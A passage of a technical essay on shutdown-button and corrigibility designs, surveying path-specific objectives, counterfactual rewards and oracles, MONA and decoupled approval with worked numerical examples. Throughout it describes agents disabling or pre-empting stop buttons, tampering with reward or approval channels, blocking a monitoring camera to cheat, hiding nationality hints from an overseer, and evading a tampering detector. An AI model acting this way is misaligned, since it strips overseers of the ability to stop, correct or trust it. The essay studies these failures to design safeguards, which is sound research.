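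Farquhar and colleagues then made the agent clumsy, with a 10% chance of acting at random at each step. It sometimes knocked the person into the river by accident, and after that it took the short way, because the person's current position was now in the river. If an outside judge subtracts 11 points for barging, a penalty the agent never sees, the clumsy agent averages 0.9, compared with −1 for the ordinary one. Farquhar and colleagues think this flexibility in adapting to the current situation is often what people want, though it also means an agent can benefit from harm it had no reason to plan.

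For a stop button, recomputing the default lets the agent take into account the evidence its own past acts have created. Suppose the operator only ever presses after the halfway point of a run, and winding down at that point scores 2. Once the agent has rushed through the first half of a fault-free run, the probability of a press is 0.6 whatever it does next. An agent that kept its original default would still use 0.05 and carry on, for a true average score of −3.4. An agent that recomputes the default takes its past rushing into account, so it uses 0.6, calculates that carrying on would average −3.4, and winds down to score 2.

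But the agent disagrees with itself over time. At the start, it thinks that rushing all the way is worth 12.55. Halfway through, it thinks that finishing the rush is worth −3.4, although nothing has happened that it couldn't have predicted. What it does depends on whether it sees the change coming:

- If it expects to carry on, it rushes, changes its mind halfway and scores 2 in every fault-free run, when continuing normally would have averaged 8.75.
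- If it correctly expects to wind down halfway, rushing looks worth only 2, so it continues normally and averages 8.75.
- If it can commit itself in advance, say by removing its own ability to wind down, it will give up as much as 3.8 points to do so. It then rushes to the end and averages −3.4, minus whatever the commitment cost.

The objective that Farquhar and colleagues define produces the good result because the agent uses the policy it expects to follow. But the agent does not take into account that rushing alarms the operator, and the result no longer holds if the agent can bind itself. For example, an agent that could rewrite its own objective would have a reason to stop recomputing the default.

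Recomputing the default looks a lot like a fix that Taylor apparently knew of. That fix let an agent respond to signs of a coming press without trying to influence the press, but it was not "reflectively consistent". The comment that mentions the fix doesn't describe it, so it may have been a different design, but recomputing the default has the same advantage and the same flaw.

The agent's later calculation disagrees with its original plan only when its own acts have changed the odds. If lightning strikes the machine and the operator reaches for the button, the original plan could already have included winding down in that case, and the later calculation agrees with it. A designer who needs the agent to respond only to outside events can therefore recompute the default without conflict. Mixed cases are harder, because the operator's hand moving towards the button looks the same whether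 lightning or the agent's rushing prompted it.

### Learning what would have happened

The calculation requires knowing what the button would have done under an action the agent didn't take. In a simulator, a designer can rerun a round with the same noise, but a real round happens only once. Farquhar and colleagues concede that experiments can't in general identify these effects when there is more than one time-step.

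These designs run into difficulty when something the agent changes affects its payoff through both a permitted path and a forbidden one. Suppose that rushing heats the machine, and that heat both spoils the output and worries the operator. Evaluating the objective means predicting the output from the temperature under rushing and the operator's reaction from the temperature under the default action, in the same round. No experiment can observe this combination, because the machine can't be hot and cool at once. Further assumptions about how the two temperatures are related can make up for the missing data, and a designer can build them into a simulator, but they may not be true of the real world.

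For a single decision, experiments can be enough. Shrivastava, Kawakami and colleagues (2026), in *Fixed-Confidence Best-Arm Identification for Causal Mediation Analysis*, look for the action with the best outcome when an intermediate variable keeps the value it would have had under a baseline action. An advertiser might want this to compare adverts without counting the effect of their position on the page. If x is the action, x₀ the baseline, z the intermediate variable and y the outcome, they estimate

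Σ y × P(y | z, do(x)) × P(z | do(x₀)),

summing over y and z. One experiment supplies the outcomes under x, and another supplies the intermediate variable under x₀. They prove that their algorithm finds the action that scores best on this formula with any required level of confidence, and they tested it on a large set of real advertising data.

The formula is right only if no unmeasured cause affects both the intermediate variable and the outcome, and data alone can't confirm this. With a stop button, the condition fails whenever the operator knows about a fault that isn't in the data. In the variant with the hidden fault and the detector, all unstopped runs are sound when the detector is attached, so the formula gives 0.78 × 10 − 0.22 × 15 = 4.5. Without the detector, it gives 4.3. An agent that used these estimates would give up as much as 0.2 points for the detector. It would be managing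 the news again, even though the correctly calculated objective is 4.3 in both cases.

Shrivastava and colleagues also point out that if an action seldom produces some value of the intermediate variable, learning what happens when it does takes many more samples. In the lamp example, a disabled button never registers a press, so the agent can never observe the payoff of "disabled, but pressed anyway", which the objective requires.

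Armstrong and Gorman (2021) base an objection on this gap in *Counterfactual control incentives*. In their example, a mobile game chooses opponents for new players to get them to buy expensive items. If a strong opponent uses a flashy mace to beat a new player, the player overrates maces and buys one. To prevent this manipulation, the designer has the system predict purchases as if the player's ranking of the items had not changed.

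Armstrong and Gorman first consider a flashy sword that works exactly like the cheap one. The player learns the same thing about swords from either opponent, so only the ranking differs. Holding the ranking fixed makes the system predict that the player will buy the cheap sword with either opponent, so it gains nothing from the manipulation.

A mace is different because it needs different skills. A player who loses to a mace learns something about using maces and also ranks them higher, and these two changes always occur together in the system's data. The design works if the system concludes that the ranking drives purchases. But the system could equally well conclude that the skill drives them, in which case holding the ranking fixed changes nothing and the system pushes maces just as before. Even if a few players learn about maces without ranking them higher, they may be unusual. Armstrong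 and Gorman imagine an artist who ignores how weapons perform and buys the mace for its looks, and whose tastes end up determining how the system treats everyone.

The same could happen with a button. An agent that has disabled its button a thousand times, and has never been stopped afterwards, may learn that a cut wire means an uninterrupted run, whatever value the button has. Its planning model then assigns disabling the button its full real value of 9, which removes the protection.

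In reply, the team that defined control incentives accepted that an agent without such an incentive may still influence a variable as a side effect, particularly if the variable shares information with the payoff. They renamed the concept "instrumental control incentive" to make this clearer. Armstrong thought the problem was "more dangerous than that", because the agent can learn to behave as if it were deliberately manipulating the variable.

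He seems to be right about agents that learn their payoffs from experience. An agent with the correct causal model would not make this mistake, but data from its own behaviour may never be enough to identify that model. Armstrong's original indifference design avoids the problem because its event is random and independent of everything the agent can see. A path-specific objective can't avoid it this way, because its advantage comes from keeping the information the button carries about its causes.

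### Side effects in a simulated recommender

A commenter on Armstrong and Gorman's post gives an example in which such a design works as intended. A recommender lines up five posts, and each appears only if the user clicked on the one before. Users click on a cat post half the time. They click on the first panda post 40% of the time, but anyone who does becomes fascinated by pandas and clicks on all the rest. A panda sequence averages 2 clicks and a cat sequence about 0.97. A recommender that calculates clicks as if opinions stayed fixed gets only 0.66 for pandas, so it shows cats. The commenter adds that if every available post changed people's opinions, this recommender would change them too.

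Farquhar and colleagues found something similar in a simulation by Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, in which 20 small neural networks learn over 2,000 steps to recommend 10 types of article to 10 types of user. Users who click on articles visit more often, and all users grow slightly more interested in whatever they see. Every 10 steps, the training procedure replaces the worst networks with copies of the best. An ordinary recommender gradually favours predictable users and makes their tastes even more predictable.

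Farquhar and colleagues treated preferences as delicate and loyalty as fair game. They changed the score that decides which networks to copy, so that it used the preferences users would have had without the recommender's influence. They tried all three estimates of the natural distribution:

- **Fixed state:** preferences stay as they were at the beginning.
- **State baseline:** each user's favourite type of article becomes slightly more popular with them at every step.
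- **Policy baseline:** preferences change as they would if the recommendations were random.

Over 100 runs, all three versions slowed the drift in preferences, and the policy baseline did slightly better than the other two. Accuracy barely fell, loyalty changed as much as before, and training took less than 15% longer. Krueger and colleagues' own remedy, which moves the networks to a new set of users at every step, reduced drift at first. But it eventually made the networks more accurate, and the preferences then drifted further.

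None of the methods stopped people's preferences from drifting. Even random recommendations caused some drift, and an accurate recommender causes more because it keeps showing people the same topics. Removing the incentive to change preferences therefore leaves the changes that accurate recommendations cause.

Farquhar and colleagues conclude that a path-specific objective makes an agent safe only if the protected variable is "stable", meaning that actions not aimed at it are unlikely to harm it. They compare a stable variable to a puzzle box, which opens under the right pressure on the right spots but survives being used as a mallet. One bad example shows that a variable is unstable, but stability is much harder to establish, because anything that can be harmed deliberately could in principle be harmed the same way by accident. In the lamp example, the button is stable as long as the agent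 can only continue or wind down, but not once it can also rush, so adding a single profitable action can break the safety guarantee.

Ward, Everitt and colleagues, writing for the Causal Incentives Working Group, compare path-specific objectives with impact measures, which penalise an agent for moving a variable away from its baseline. Such a penalty would discourage the agent from rushing, but it would also give the agent a reason to prevent changes it didn't cause, such as a user taking up a new interest, so the control incentive would return. Ward and colleagues acknowledge that path-specific objectives don't address feedback loops such as echo chambers.

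### Related designs from 2025 and 2026

*Resist and Update* (2026) applies a similar idea inside language models, which sometimes change their answers because of a user's pressure rather than evidence. Its method finds a small set of internal quantities that carry the model's answer, confidence and caveats, and sets them to the values they would have had without the pressure. In three families of models, the answers then resisted pressure but still changed in response to evidence.

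The method needs two passes through the model, one to find the reference values and one to use them, like the two runs in Pearl's calculation. Combining them in a single pass lost part of the effect. The experiment gives some evidence that a system can block one influence on a variable and keep the others. It doesn't test the rushing problem, because the influence it blocks comes from the user, not from the model's own actions.

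In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) also remove control incentives, but they do so by training an agent to maximise only the reward for its current step. Part of that reward is an overseer's judgement of how useful the action will be later. They prove that the agent has a control incentive over its current state and reward, but none over later ones. The agent can still gain by misleading the overseer who judges the current step.

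One test in the MONA paper includes something like a stop button. The agent earns a point for each box it pushes into a hole, and a camera ends the episode when it detects a box going in. An agent trained in the ordinary way learned to block the camera with one box so that it could push both into the hole. The MONA agent pushed in one box, which ended the episode.

MONA has no protected variable and no default action, so it isn't a path-specific objective. It also doesn't have to cut the link between an action and a later press, because the overseer, not the agent, forecasts the press. If the overseer knows that rushing alarms the operator, they can refuse to approve it, and the agent won't rush. But if the overseer doesn't know this and approves rushing, the agent will make the same mistake as before.

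The two designs share a weakness. The overseer's approval must not depend on the action's actual consequences, just as the natural distribution must not depend on the action itself. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues demonstrated this with a language model that summarized loan applications to remove the applicant's nationality, then decided on each loan from the summary. They constructed the data so that nationality always predicted the right decision. When they based approval on the decisions of a frozen copy of the model, the agent learned to hint at nationality through the tone of its summaries, and the frozen copy picked up the hints. When approval came from a rater who judged only the summary, the agent's decisions didn't depend on nationality.

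## Designs that pay for what would have happened

A path-specific objective scores a real action against a hypothetical state of the button. A counterfactual reward goes further by making the reward depend on what would have happened under another policy. The agent may still be able to change what actually happens, but doing so no longer changes its reward.

### Wristbands as evidence of age

The concert robot from Armstrong and O'Rourke is an example of this design. Half the guests are old enough to drink. The robot can judge a guest's age by their looks, or it can ask for identification and lose 1 point. At the bar, it earns 1 point for each drink it serves to a guest with a wristband and loses 1 point for each drink it serves to anyone else.

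If the robot sorts guests honestly by their looks, it is wrong about a third of them. Humans catch and correct a hundredth of those mistakes, and fine the robot 1 point for each. Half the guests end up with a wristband and get a drink, so the robot averages

1/2 − 1/300 = 149/300.

If it gives everybody a wristband, half the wristbands are mistakes, and humans catch one for every 200 guests. The robot pays a fine for that guest and serves the other 199:

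199/200 − 1/200 = 99/100.

Armstrong and O'Rourke's "policy counterfactual" changes what the robot earns at the bar. It replaces "this guest has a wristband" with "this guest would have a wristband if the robot asked everybody for identification". The robot can't observe this, so it infers the starting state from its evidence, works out where the default policy would have led from each possible starting state, and averages:

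Σ P(s | h) × P(wristband | s, default policy),

where h is everything the robot has observed and s is the starting state. Asking for identification always reveals a guest's age, so the sum is just the probability that the guest is an adult. A drink for somebody who looks old enough is then worth 2/3 − 1/3 = 1/3, and a drink for somebody who looks too young is worth −1/3. Giving the second guest a wristband doesn't make them any older. It only adds an average of 1/300 in fines, so the robot goes back to sorting guests honestly.

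The default policy works as a reference because it reveals the right fact, but it would be a bad policy to follow. Under the original rewards it averages −1 per guest, because the robot is penalized for checking everybody and then serves drinks at random.

Suppose instead that the default is to give nobody a wristband. An adult would then have one only after a human check, so serving someone the robot knows is an adult is worth 0.01 − 0.99 = −0.98, and the robot serves nobody. If the default is to give everybody a wristband, a known child would keep theirs 99% of the time. Serving that child is worth 0.99 − 0.01 = 0.98, and the robot serves everybody. In both cases the robot's estimates of people's ages are unchanged, but its reward depends on the wristbands people would have had under the default.

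### Learning a reward without steering it

An agent may have to learn its whole reward function from people while it is already acting on what it has learned. Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, compare this to a child who asks one parent whether to become a banker or a doctor, and adopts the answer as its goal. Banking pays 10 and medicine pays 1. How much the child can steer its own goal depends on what the parents would say:

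- **Riggable:** the mother is certain to say "banker" and the father "doctor". The child chooses its goal by choosing whom to ask.
- **Unriggable:** each parent is equally likely to give either answer, independently of the other. The expected reward function is the same whomever the child asks, but if the parents happen to disagree, the child's choice still settles the matter.
- **Uninfluenceable:** the parents always agree. The answer is a fact about the world, and the child can only discover it.

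Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, but an unriggable process can still go badly wrong. In another example, a coin toss decides whether an agent plays white or black at chess, and the agent earns 1 if its own side wins. Before the toss, it can arrange to earn the 1 if the other side wins instead. The probability that it will want white to win is 1/2 either way, so the process is unriggable. But losing at chess on purpose is much easier than winning, so the agent arranges to be rewarded for losing.

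Riggable processes are worse. Suppose asking the mother lowers the child's score by 1 point whichever career it ends up with. The child still asks her, because it then gets 9 points instead of the 1 it would get after asking the father. It loses a point by the standards of both careers. Armstrong and colleagues prove that an agent with an unriggable process never does this, and that for any riggable process, some relabelling of the reward functions makes the agent do it.

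They also show how to make any process uninfluenceable. An agent told to maximise the reward that somebody will write in an envelope an hour from now can write the reward itself. An agent told to maximise the reward that somebody *would have written* if nobody had turned the agent on gains nothing by doing so, because its note carries no information about what would otherwise have been in the envelope.

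Armstrong and colleagues tried this in a small grid world where the agent can collect money or a stethoscope, and each step lowers its reward by 0.1. The father stands nearer than the mother, but they counted the mother's answer as correct. The standard agent treats the two careers as equally likely until it visits a parent, then adopts that parent's answer. The counterfactual agent uses the answer it would have heard if it had walked straight to the mother.

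| What the parents would say | What the standard agent does | Its real score | Counterfactual agent's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mother "banker", father "doctor" | Visits the mother, then takes the money | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both "doctor" | Asks nobody and takes the money | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| Either answer from each, at even odds | Asks the father and obeys him | 2.45 | 5.0 |

The middle row shows miscalibration. The standard agent knows that both parents would say "doctor", but it acts as if "banker" had a probability of 1/2, and it expects to score 4.9. It keeps that false probability by not asking. The counterfactual agent acts on the probability in its world model, so here the counterfactual reward removes an error that an ordinary learning process creates.

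### Corrections that no longer count

*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) applies the idea to an agent whose user can update its reward function while it runs. In the paper's example, the agent pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. The user wants diamonds, but the agent is initially rewarded for rocks, and the user will correct this if the agent visits. The agent can also step on tiles that flip the sign of the reward for each kind of object. An ordinary agent makes both rewards positive and collects everything.

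The counterfactual agent evaluates a plan like this:

1. It predicts the states, actions and reward updates that would follow from the plan.
2. From those predictions and the record so far, it infers what the user wants.
3. It works out which updates the user would have made if the agent had followed a fixed safe policy, such as walking to the user and staying there.
4. It scores the states from step 1 with the reward functions from step 3.

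Under the safe policy, the user would have switched the reward to diamonds, so the agent collects diamonds and gains nothing by flipping the tiles. Under assumptions that Everitt and colleagues spell out (such as that the reward function affects the world only through the agent's actions), the agent's only remaining reason to influence the real updates is to make them more informative about the hypothetical ones. They warn that even this could be a problem if the agent forcefully interrogates the user.

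The agent can learn to estimate the hypothetical updates if the user reacts the same way in the real and hypothetical worlds. But it may ignore a real update that the user wouldn't have made under the safe policy. I think this is a bigger drawback than it sounds, because people often correct an agent for something it has just done. For example, if the safe policy is only to stand beside the user, the agent would break nothing under that policy, so the user would never have told it to stop breaking things.

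The lamp example shows how much control people can lose. Suppose the agent gets 10 points for stopping if the operator would have pressed the button during a normal run, and 10 for continuing otherwise. The lamp still works as a warning because it is evidence about what the operator would have done. Now the agent rushes a fault-free round, and the operator presses the button. Operators press it in 60% of rushed, fault-free rounds, but would have pressed it in only 5% if the agent had run normally. If every operator who would stop a normal run would also stop a rushed one, the probability that this press would have happened anyway is 0.05/0.6, or one in twelve. Stopping is worth about 0.8 points on average and continuing about 9.2, so the agent continues even though the operator has pressed the button.

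An agent paid for what would have happened has accurate beliefs, including that the operator has pressed the button and why, but the actual press doesn't affect its reward. Armstrong and O'Rourke describe a similar limitation in their policy counterfactual, which they don't recommend if people want to use the event to control the agent in the actual world. Causal indifference has the opposite fault, since that agent obeys the button but ignores the lamp.

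Everitt and colleagues suggest giving the user a second way to intervene. The designer can make the agent indifferent to changes in the process that turns updates into rewards. If the counterfactual rule causes problems, the user can then replace it with one that always uses the current reward function, and the agent has no reason to resist. But the user has to notice the problem and have access to the process, and an ordinary press still has no effect.

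### An oracle that earns nothing when people read its answer

In this literature, an oracle is an AI that only answers questions. It can still manipulate people through its answers, or make a forecast come true by announcing it. *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) proposes a "counterfactual oracle" to prevent this. With some small probability, the system hides the answer from everyone, which the paper calls an erasure, and an automatic process scores the answer once the outcome is known. If there is no erasure, people read the answer and the oracle gets a score of 0.

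If F is the quantity in question, o the oracle's answer and S a proper scoring rule, the reward is S(F, o) if the answer is erased and 0 otherwise. Only erased answers affect the oracle's score, so its best answer is E[F | erasure], the expected value of F when nobody reads the answer. An erased answer can't influence F, and the oracle gains no reward by manipulating readers.

Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small neural network this way to forecast the profits of 26 imaginary companies. If investors read a forecast, the company makes 70% of the profit it would otherwise have made, plus 60% of the forecast. A company that would have made 6 gets a forecast of 6 and makes 4.2 + 3.6 = 7.8. The network's error fell to zero when nobody read its forecasts, but not when people did. An oracle rewarded for the accuracy of published forecasts could instead forecast 10.5, which would come true because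 4.2 + 6.3 = 10.5.

The counterfactual forecast is more useful when people want to prevent what it predicts. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) notes that anyone who asks an oracle about future risks wants its predictions to be self-defeating. Suppose a machine has a worn bearing on a fifth of days, which the oracle's instruments detect. Without a service, the machine breaks down on 90% of those days and on 5% of the others. The staff service it whenever they read a forecast above 50%, which cuts the risk to 10%.

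On a day with a worn bearing, no published forecast can be right. Anything above 50% leads to a service and a breakdown risk of 10%, while anything lower leads to no service and a risk of 90%. An oracle scored by squared error on published forecasts does best by forecasting about 50%, which is wrong by 40 points either way. The counterfactual oracle forecasts 90%, so the staff service the machine and it breaks down one time in ten. An auditor who checked only the published forecasts would call this oracle badly miscalibrated, even though its forecast is exactly right on the erased days.

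The staff also must not pursue an erased question any further. Armstrong and O'Rourke warn against asking a second oracle, because the first may anticipate this. In the bearing example, the first oracle would expect the staff to read "90%" from the second and service the machine, so it would forecast 10%. On ordinary days, the staff would read that 10% and do nothing, and the machine would break down 90% of the time.

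### When erasure depends on the situation

This depends on the erasures being random. Suppose the oracle can't see the bearing. With random erasures, it forecasts the overall risk without a service, which is 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.05 = 22%.

Now suppose that answers go missing because a network cable works loose. A worn bearing shakes the machine, so the cable comes loose on 5% of days with a worn bearing and 1% of the others. Given an erasure, the probability of a worn bearing is

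0.2 × 0.05 / (0.2 × 0.05 + 0.8 × 0.01) = 0.56.

The oracle therefore forecasts a risk of 0.56 × 0.9 + 0.44 × 0.05 = 52%, which is the risk on days when the staff don't see the forecast. On days when they do see it, the risk without a service is only 21%. But the forecast of 52% is above their threshold, so they service the machine every day.

The oracle's world model may put the probability of a worn bearing at exactly 0.2, but the oracle's effective probability is 0.56 because it is rewarded only on erased days. More training won't correct this, since the outcomes on further erased days will keep matching its forecast of 52%.

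Letting people choose when to erase can do more damage. If the staff cancel the erasure whenever a warning lamp is lit, no answer on those days is ever scored, so the oracle has no reason to give a true one on the days that matter most. If the oracle can affect the erasures and its score is minus the squared error, it also has a reason to prevent them, because an erasure can only lose it points. If scores are always positive, it has a reason to cause them.

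A designer could avoid real erasures. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) draws the oracle's problem as two linked copies of the world, one where people read the answer and one where they don't, with the reward attached only to the second. In *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems*, the erasures happen only in the planning world. Neither design loses answers or needs a random device. But there are then no erased days on which to score the forecasts, so their accuracy depends on the system's model of a situation that may never occur.

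### Randomising the variable for real

If a random draw already sets a variable in the real world, as in a randomised trial, an intervention on that variable has no causal arrows to delete. This is why the forecasts of a randomly erased oracle are right about the days they describe. It also suggests repairing designs that use an imaginary intervention by actually setting the variable at random, at least sometimes, and rewarding the agent only for those occasions.

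In Armstrong and O'Rourke's "causal counterfactual" design for the wristband example, a drink affects the robot's reward only if humans checked that guest's identification. The drink then adds 1 if the guest is an adult and subtracts 1 if the guest is a child. The design works because the robot can't influence who gets checked, a check leaves the guest with the correct wristband whatever the robot did, and the robot can never be sure that nobody checked.

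The robot therefore gains nothing at the bar by handing out extra wristbands. But the real wristband still matters, because once wristbands have been assigned, the robot acts as if the ordinary rule applied and serves only guests who have one. People can still change whom the robot serves by correcting a wristband, a form of control that the policy counterfactual takes away.

Randomising helps when the designer wants behaviour suited to the random cases, such as unread forecasts or checked guests, but it can't restore a correlation that exists only in the other cases. Taylor's agent, for example, plans only for the rare rounds where a random event sets the button. The lamp doesn't predict a press in those rounds, so the agent is right to ignore it. But it will also ignore the lamp in the other rounds, where the operator controls the button.

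It also makes the training signal rare. Serving a drink to a guest who looks old enough, has a wristband and has not led to a fine for the robot earns an average of 2/299 of a point, down from 1. If the effort of serving a drink subtracted 0.01 points, the robot would stop serving. The designer can multiply the reward by 100, but a learning system has more trouble learning from a large, rare reward than from a small one for every drink.

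The oracle learns only from erased episodes. If it needs 500 of them and the erasure rate is 1%, people have to ask 50,000 questions and lose 500 answers. Rare events take far longer to learn, since a fault that occurs once in 10,000 rounds coincides with a 1% erasure once in a million rounds. Raising the erasure rate speeds up learning but hides more answers from the people who asked.

### Decoupled approval

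An agent can get the benefit of randomisation at every step if the designer randomises which action the supervisor is asked about, rather than randomising events themselves. Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, consider an agent that learns from a supervisor's approval but can tamper with the channel that carries it. Ordinarily, the agent receives feedback on the action it takes, so an action that corrupts the feedback also receives the corrupted feedback. In decoupled approval, the agent draws two actions independently from its current policy. It carries out one, asks the supervisor about the other, and learns only from the supervisor's answer.

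Suppose the agent works or tampers with equal probability. The supervisor scores working 1 and tampering 0, but tampering adds 10 to the feedback the agent receives.

| Feedback on | Ordinary approval | Decoupled approval |
|---|---|---|
| Working | 1 | 1 + 0.5 × 10 = 6 |
| Tampering | 0 + 10 = 10 | 0 + 0.5 × 10 = 5 |

Tampering scores 9 points higher than working under ordinary approval. With decoupled approval, the corruption raises both averages by 5, so working keeps the 1-point lead that reflects the supervisor's real preference.

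Uesato and colleagues prove this for a standard learning rule, which raises the probability of the queried action k in proportion to the feedback. If δ(k) is the supervisor's true score, c the corruption and π(k) the probability of choosing k, the average update is

E[(δ(k) + c) ∇ log π(k)] = E[δ(k) ∇ log π(k)] + E[c] × E[∇ log π(k)].

The corruption separates out because it depends on the action the agent took, not on k. The last factor is zero because the probabilities always add up to 1, so the agent can't make every action more likely at once. This leaves the update the agent would have received from honest feedback.

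They tested the method in a simulated 3D world where the agent collects apples. The agent receives feedback as the distance between two blocks, which it can push.

| Agent | Episodes with tampering | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary rewards | 78% | 1.0 |
| Ordinary rewards, with a penalty for detected tampering | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval of the action taken | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval | 6% | 13.7 |
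| True rewards that the agent can't corrupt | 6% | 14.8 |

Most of the improvement comes from the approval itself. The agent maximises it one step at a time, so it has no reason to set up future chances to tamper. Decoupling removes most of the remaining tampering, and the 6% left matches the rate for an agent with nothing to gain from tampering. The penalty failed because the agent learned to move the blocks a little at a time without setting off the detector. These results are averages over two training runs. The approval came from a network that had already learned the task from true rewards, whereas a human supervisor would have to judge actions that nobody took, which is harder than judging actions they can watch.

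The proof also assumes that tampering raises the feedback on every query equally. Uesato and colleagues think this assumption is too strong for many real settings, because some actions may raise the feedback only on queries about themselves. For example, an agent might persuade its supervisor that persuasion is good. If tampering in the small example adds its 10 points only to queries about tampering, those queries average 5 and queries about working average 1, so the protection fails. It would hold if the agent tampered less than a tenth of the time, since the corruption would then add less than 1 point on average. Uesato and colleagues suspect that a weaker guarantee of this kind is possible, but they don't prove one.

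MONA also relies on step-by-step approval, but it doesn't sample a separate query. How well its agent behaves depends on how good the overseer's forecasts are. Farquhar and colleagues added noise to these forecasts in the world with the boxes and camera, and found that the agent could still learn the intended behaviour, though it sometimes had to plan a few steps ahead for itself. They also accept a loss of performance, because the agent won't learn a good strategy that its overseer can't recognise as good.

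Those forecasts came from a known good policy, with or without added noise. Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, replaced them with learned forecasts, using one model to predict the intended behaviour and another to predict cheating. In the original training runs, ordinary learning led to cheating in 91.5% of episodes, while MONA led to none and produced the intended behaviour in 99.9%. Heath's best learned overseer also produced no cheating, but the agent behaved as intended in only 11.9% of episodes. Heath attributes this to too little training, since the pilot runs lasted at most 3,072 steps, compared with about a million in the original. An agent that rarely pushes one box into the hole has had little chance to discover that it could block the camera and push in two, so the absence of cheating is weak evidence that learned approval is safe.

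## Test: can the agent be made to lose bets?

*A shutdown problem proposal*, by Wentworth and Lorell, describes a design with two subagents. Jessica Taylor objected that the AI would bet heavily that the button was independent of the human pressing it, and so could lose money to any agent that knew the two were correlated. Her objection applies to every design that intervenes on the whole button. It also suggests a test, in which an auditor offers the agent a trade to find out which probabilities it acts on. Asking the agent for a forecast may not reveal them.

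### The price of a ticket

In the lamp example, before the lamp has shown anything, someone offers the agent a ticket that pays 1 point if there is a fault and the operator doesn't press stop. Faults occur in 20% of rounds and the operator misses one in ten of them, so the ticket pays out in 2% of rounds and is worth 0.02 points. A planner with a fixed weight of 0.22 on a press multiplies the 0.2 chance of a fault by the 0.78 weight on no press, so it will pay up to 0.156 points, nearly eight times what the ticket is worth.

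It misprices the other three combinations by the same amount:

| The ticket pays 1 if there is | Real worth | Agent's price |
|---|---|---|
| A fault and a press | 0.18 | 0.044 |
| A fault and no press | 0.02 | 0.156 |
| No fault and a press | 0.04 | 0.176 |
| No fault and no press | 0.76 | 0.624 |

An outsider can sell the agent the two overpriced tickets and buy the other two from it, gaining 4 × 0.136 = 0.544 points a round on average. She can do even better by waiting for the lamp. When it lights, the ticket on a fault and no press is worth 0.1, but the agent will pay up to 0.78 for it. If the agent takes bets of any size, an outsider who watches the lamp and reinvests her winnings can typically multiply her money by about 1.35 a round, which corresponds to the agent's loss of 0.44 bits.

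Taylor's own bet is even simpler. As long as the agent leaves the button alone, the button always ends up in the state the operator chose. In the planning model, the button's final state and the operator's choice are independent, so they match with probability 0.22² + 0.78² ≈ 0.66. The agent will therefore accept 0.67 points in exchange for promising to pay 1 point if they match, and it will lose 0.33 points every round.

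Forbidding the agent to gamble would have limited effect, because ordinary contracts can amount to the same bet. A warranty that covers faults the operator misses is one example, and an agent that buys services for a business will encounter many such contracts.

### A trader that uses the accurate model

A reply to Taylor accepted the point but didn't consider it fatal, since corrigible agents will probably be inefficient in some ways. It also suggested adding a subagent that doesn't care what the AI does and only tries to make money on the AI's internal betting market. This trader would use the original model, with the button's causes intact, and its trades would move the AI's probabilities closer to the truth. The reply left open whether the trader would give the AI a new reason to influence the button.

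A simple version of the market shows why it might. Suppose the working subagent and the shutdown subagent each hold 25% of the influence over the AI's actions, and the trader holds 50%. Each puts all its influence into a shared pool, betting on "pressed" and "unpressed" in proportion to the probabilities it acts on. Each then receives a share of the pool proportional to its stake on the outcome that occurs.

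With the lamp on, the trader bets 45 on "pressed" and 5 on "unpressed". The shutdown subagent bets its 25 on "pressed", and the working subagent bets its 25 on "unpressed". The pool's implied probability of a press is then 70%, compared with 50% without the trader. With the lamp off, it is 27.5%. The implied probability now depends on the lamp, but it is still closer to 50% than the true probabilities, which are 90% with the lamp on and 5% with it off.

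But the trader now has a stake in whether the button is pressed. With the lamp on, it will hold 64% of the influence after a press and 17% otherwise, so raising the probability of a press from 0.9 to 1 would give it another 4.8 percentage points on average. With the lamp off, it would gain from disabling the button. Its model includes the arrow from the AI's actions to the button, so it can work out how to do either. The other two subagents would ask only to be compensated for other losses, such as the 1 point lost by disabling the button, because in their planning models such actions have no effect on whether anybody presses it.

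The trader's success also reduces the shutdown subagent's control after a press to only 36%, whereas in the original arrangement it would have full control. The trader might sell its share, since it doesn't care about the AI's actions as such, but it would care about them again if there were later presses to bet on.

A designer could pay the trader in a currency that buys no influence. The trader would then be unable to act on its stake, but it could still protect the AI from outsiders by offering the other subagents better prices than they could get elsewhere, which would keep their losses inside the system. However, the subagents would still score plans in their own altered models, and the AI would still ignore the lamp when deciding whether to continue working.

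### Paying the agent to touch the button

Wentworth and Lorell feared that bets with outsiders would give the AI a reason to influence the button. That depends on what the outsider pays for.

A bet on the button's state alone gives the agent no such reason, because in its planning model nothing it does can change whether it wins. A bet that also depends on the button's causes is more dangerous. Suppose the agent holds 100 tickets that win if there is a fault and no press. It values them at 15.6 points in total, but would value them at 78 if it broke the machine. It would give up to 62 points to cause a fault, even though the operator would probably notice and the tickets would really be worth only 10.

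An outsider can also pay the agent to disable the button. Suppose somebody has bet 100 points that the operator won't press stop, and then the lamp lights. Disabling the button would raise the bettor's expected winnings by 90 points, and the agent will do it for anything over the 1 point it loses by disabling it. No intervention on the button prevents this, because the payment reaches the agent by a path that doesn't run through the button. An ordinary planner can take bribes too, but if it stood to lose from the change in the odds, it would also charge for that loss.

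### Demski's Dutch book

The agent's losses so far depend on prices that are wrong but consistent with one another. A single set of probabilities produces all four ticket prices, and the outsider who trades on them still loses in 6% of rounds. A Dutch book is a stronger kind of exploitation, in which the agent accepts a set of bets one by one that together lose it money whatever happens. The bookmaker who offers the bets knows no more than the agent.

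Decision theorists have looked for Dutch books against causal decision theory, in which an agent evaluates a choice by intervening on it rather than conditioning on it, as in evidential decision theory. Abram Demski (2018), in *A Rationality Condition for CDT Is That It Equal EDT (Part 2)*, starts from a rigged game of matching pennies in which the opponent sees the agent's move before replying. The agent always scores 0, but a causal agent comes to expect 1/2 from each move because it holds the opponent's reply fixed when comparing heads with tails. It therefore turns down an offer of 1/4 to sit out. Demski proposes that nobody should be able to systematically correct an agent's causal estimates, as anyone could here by replacing 1/2 with 0.

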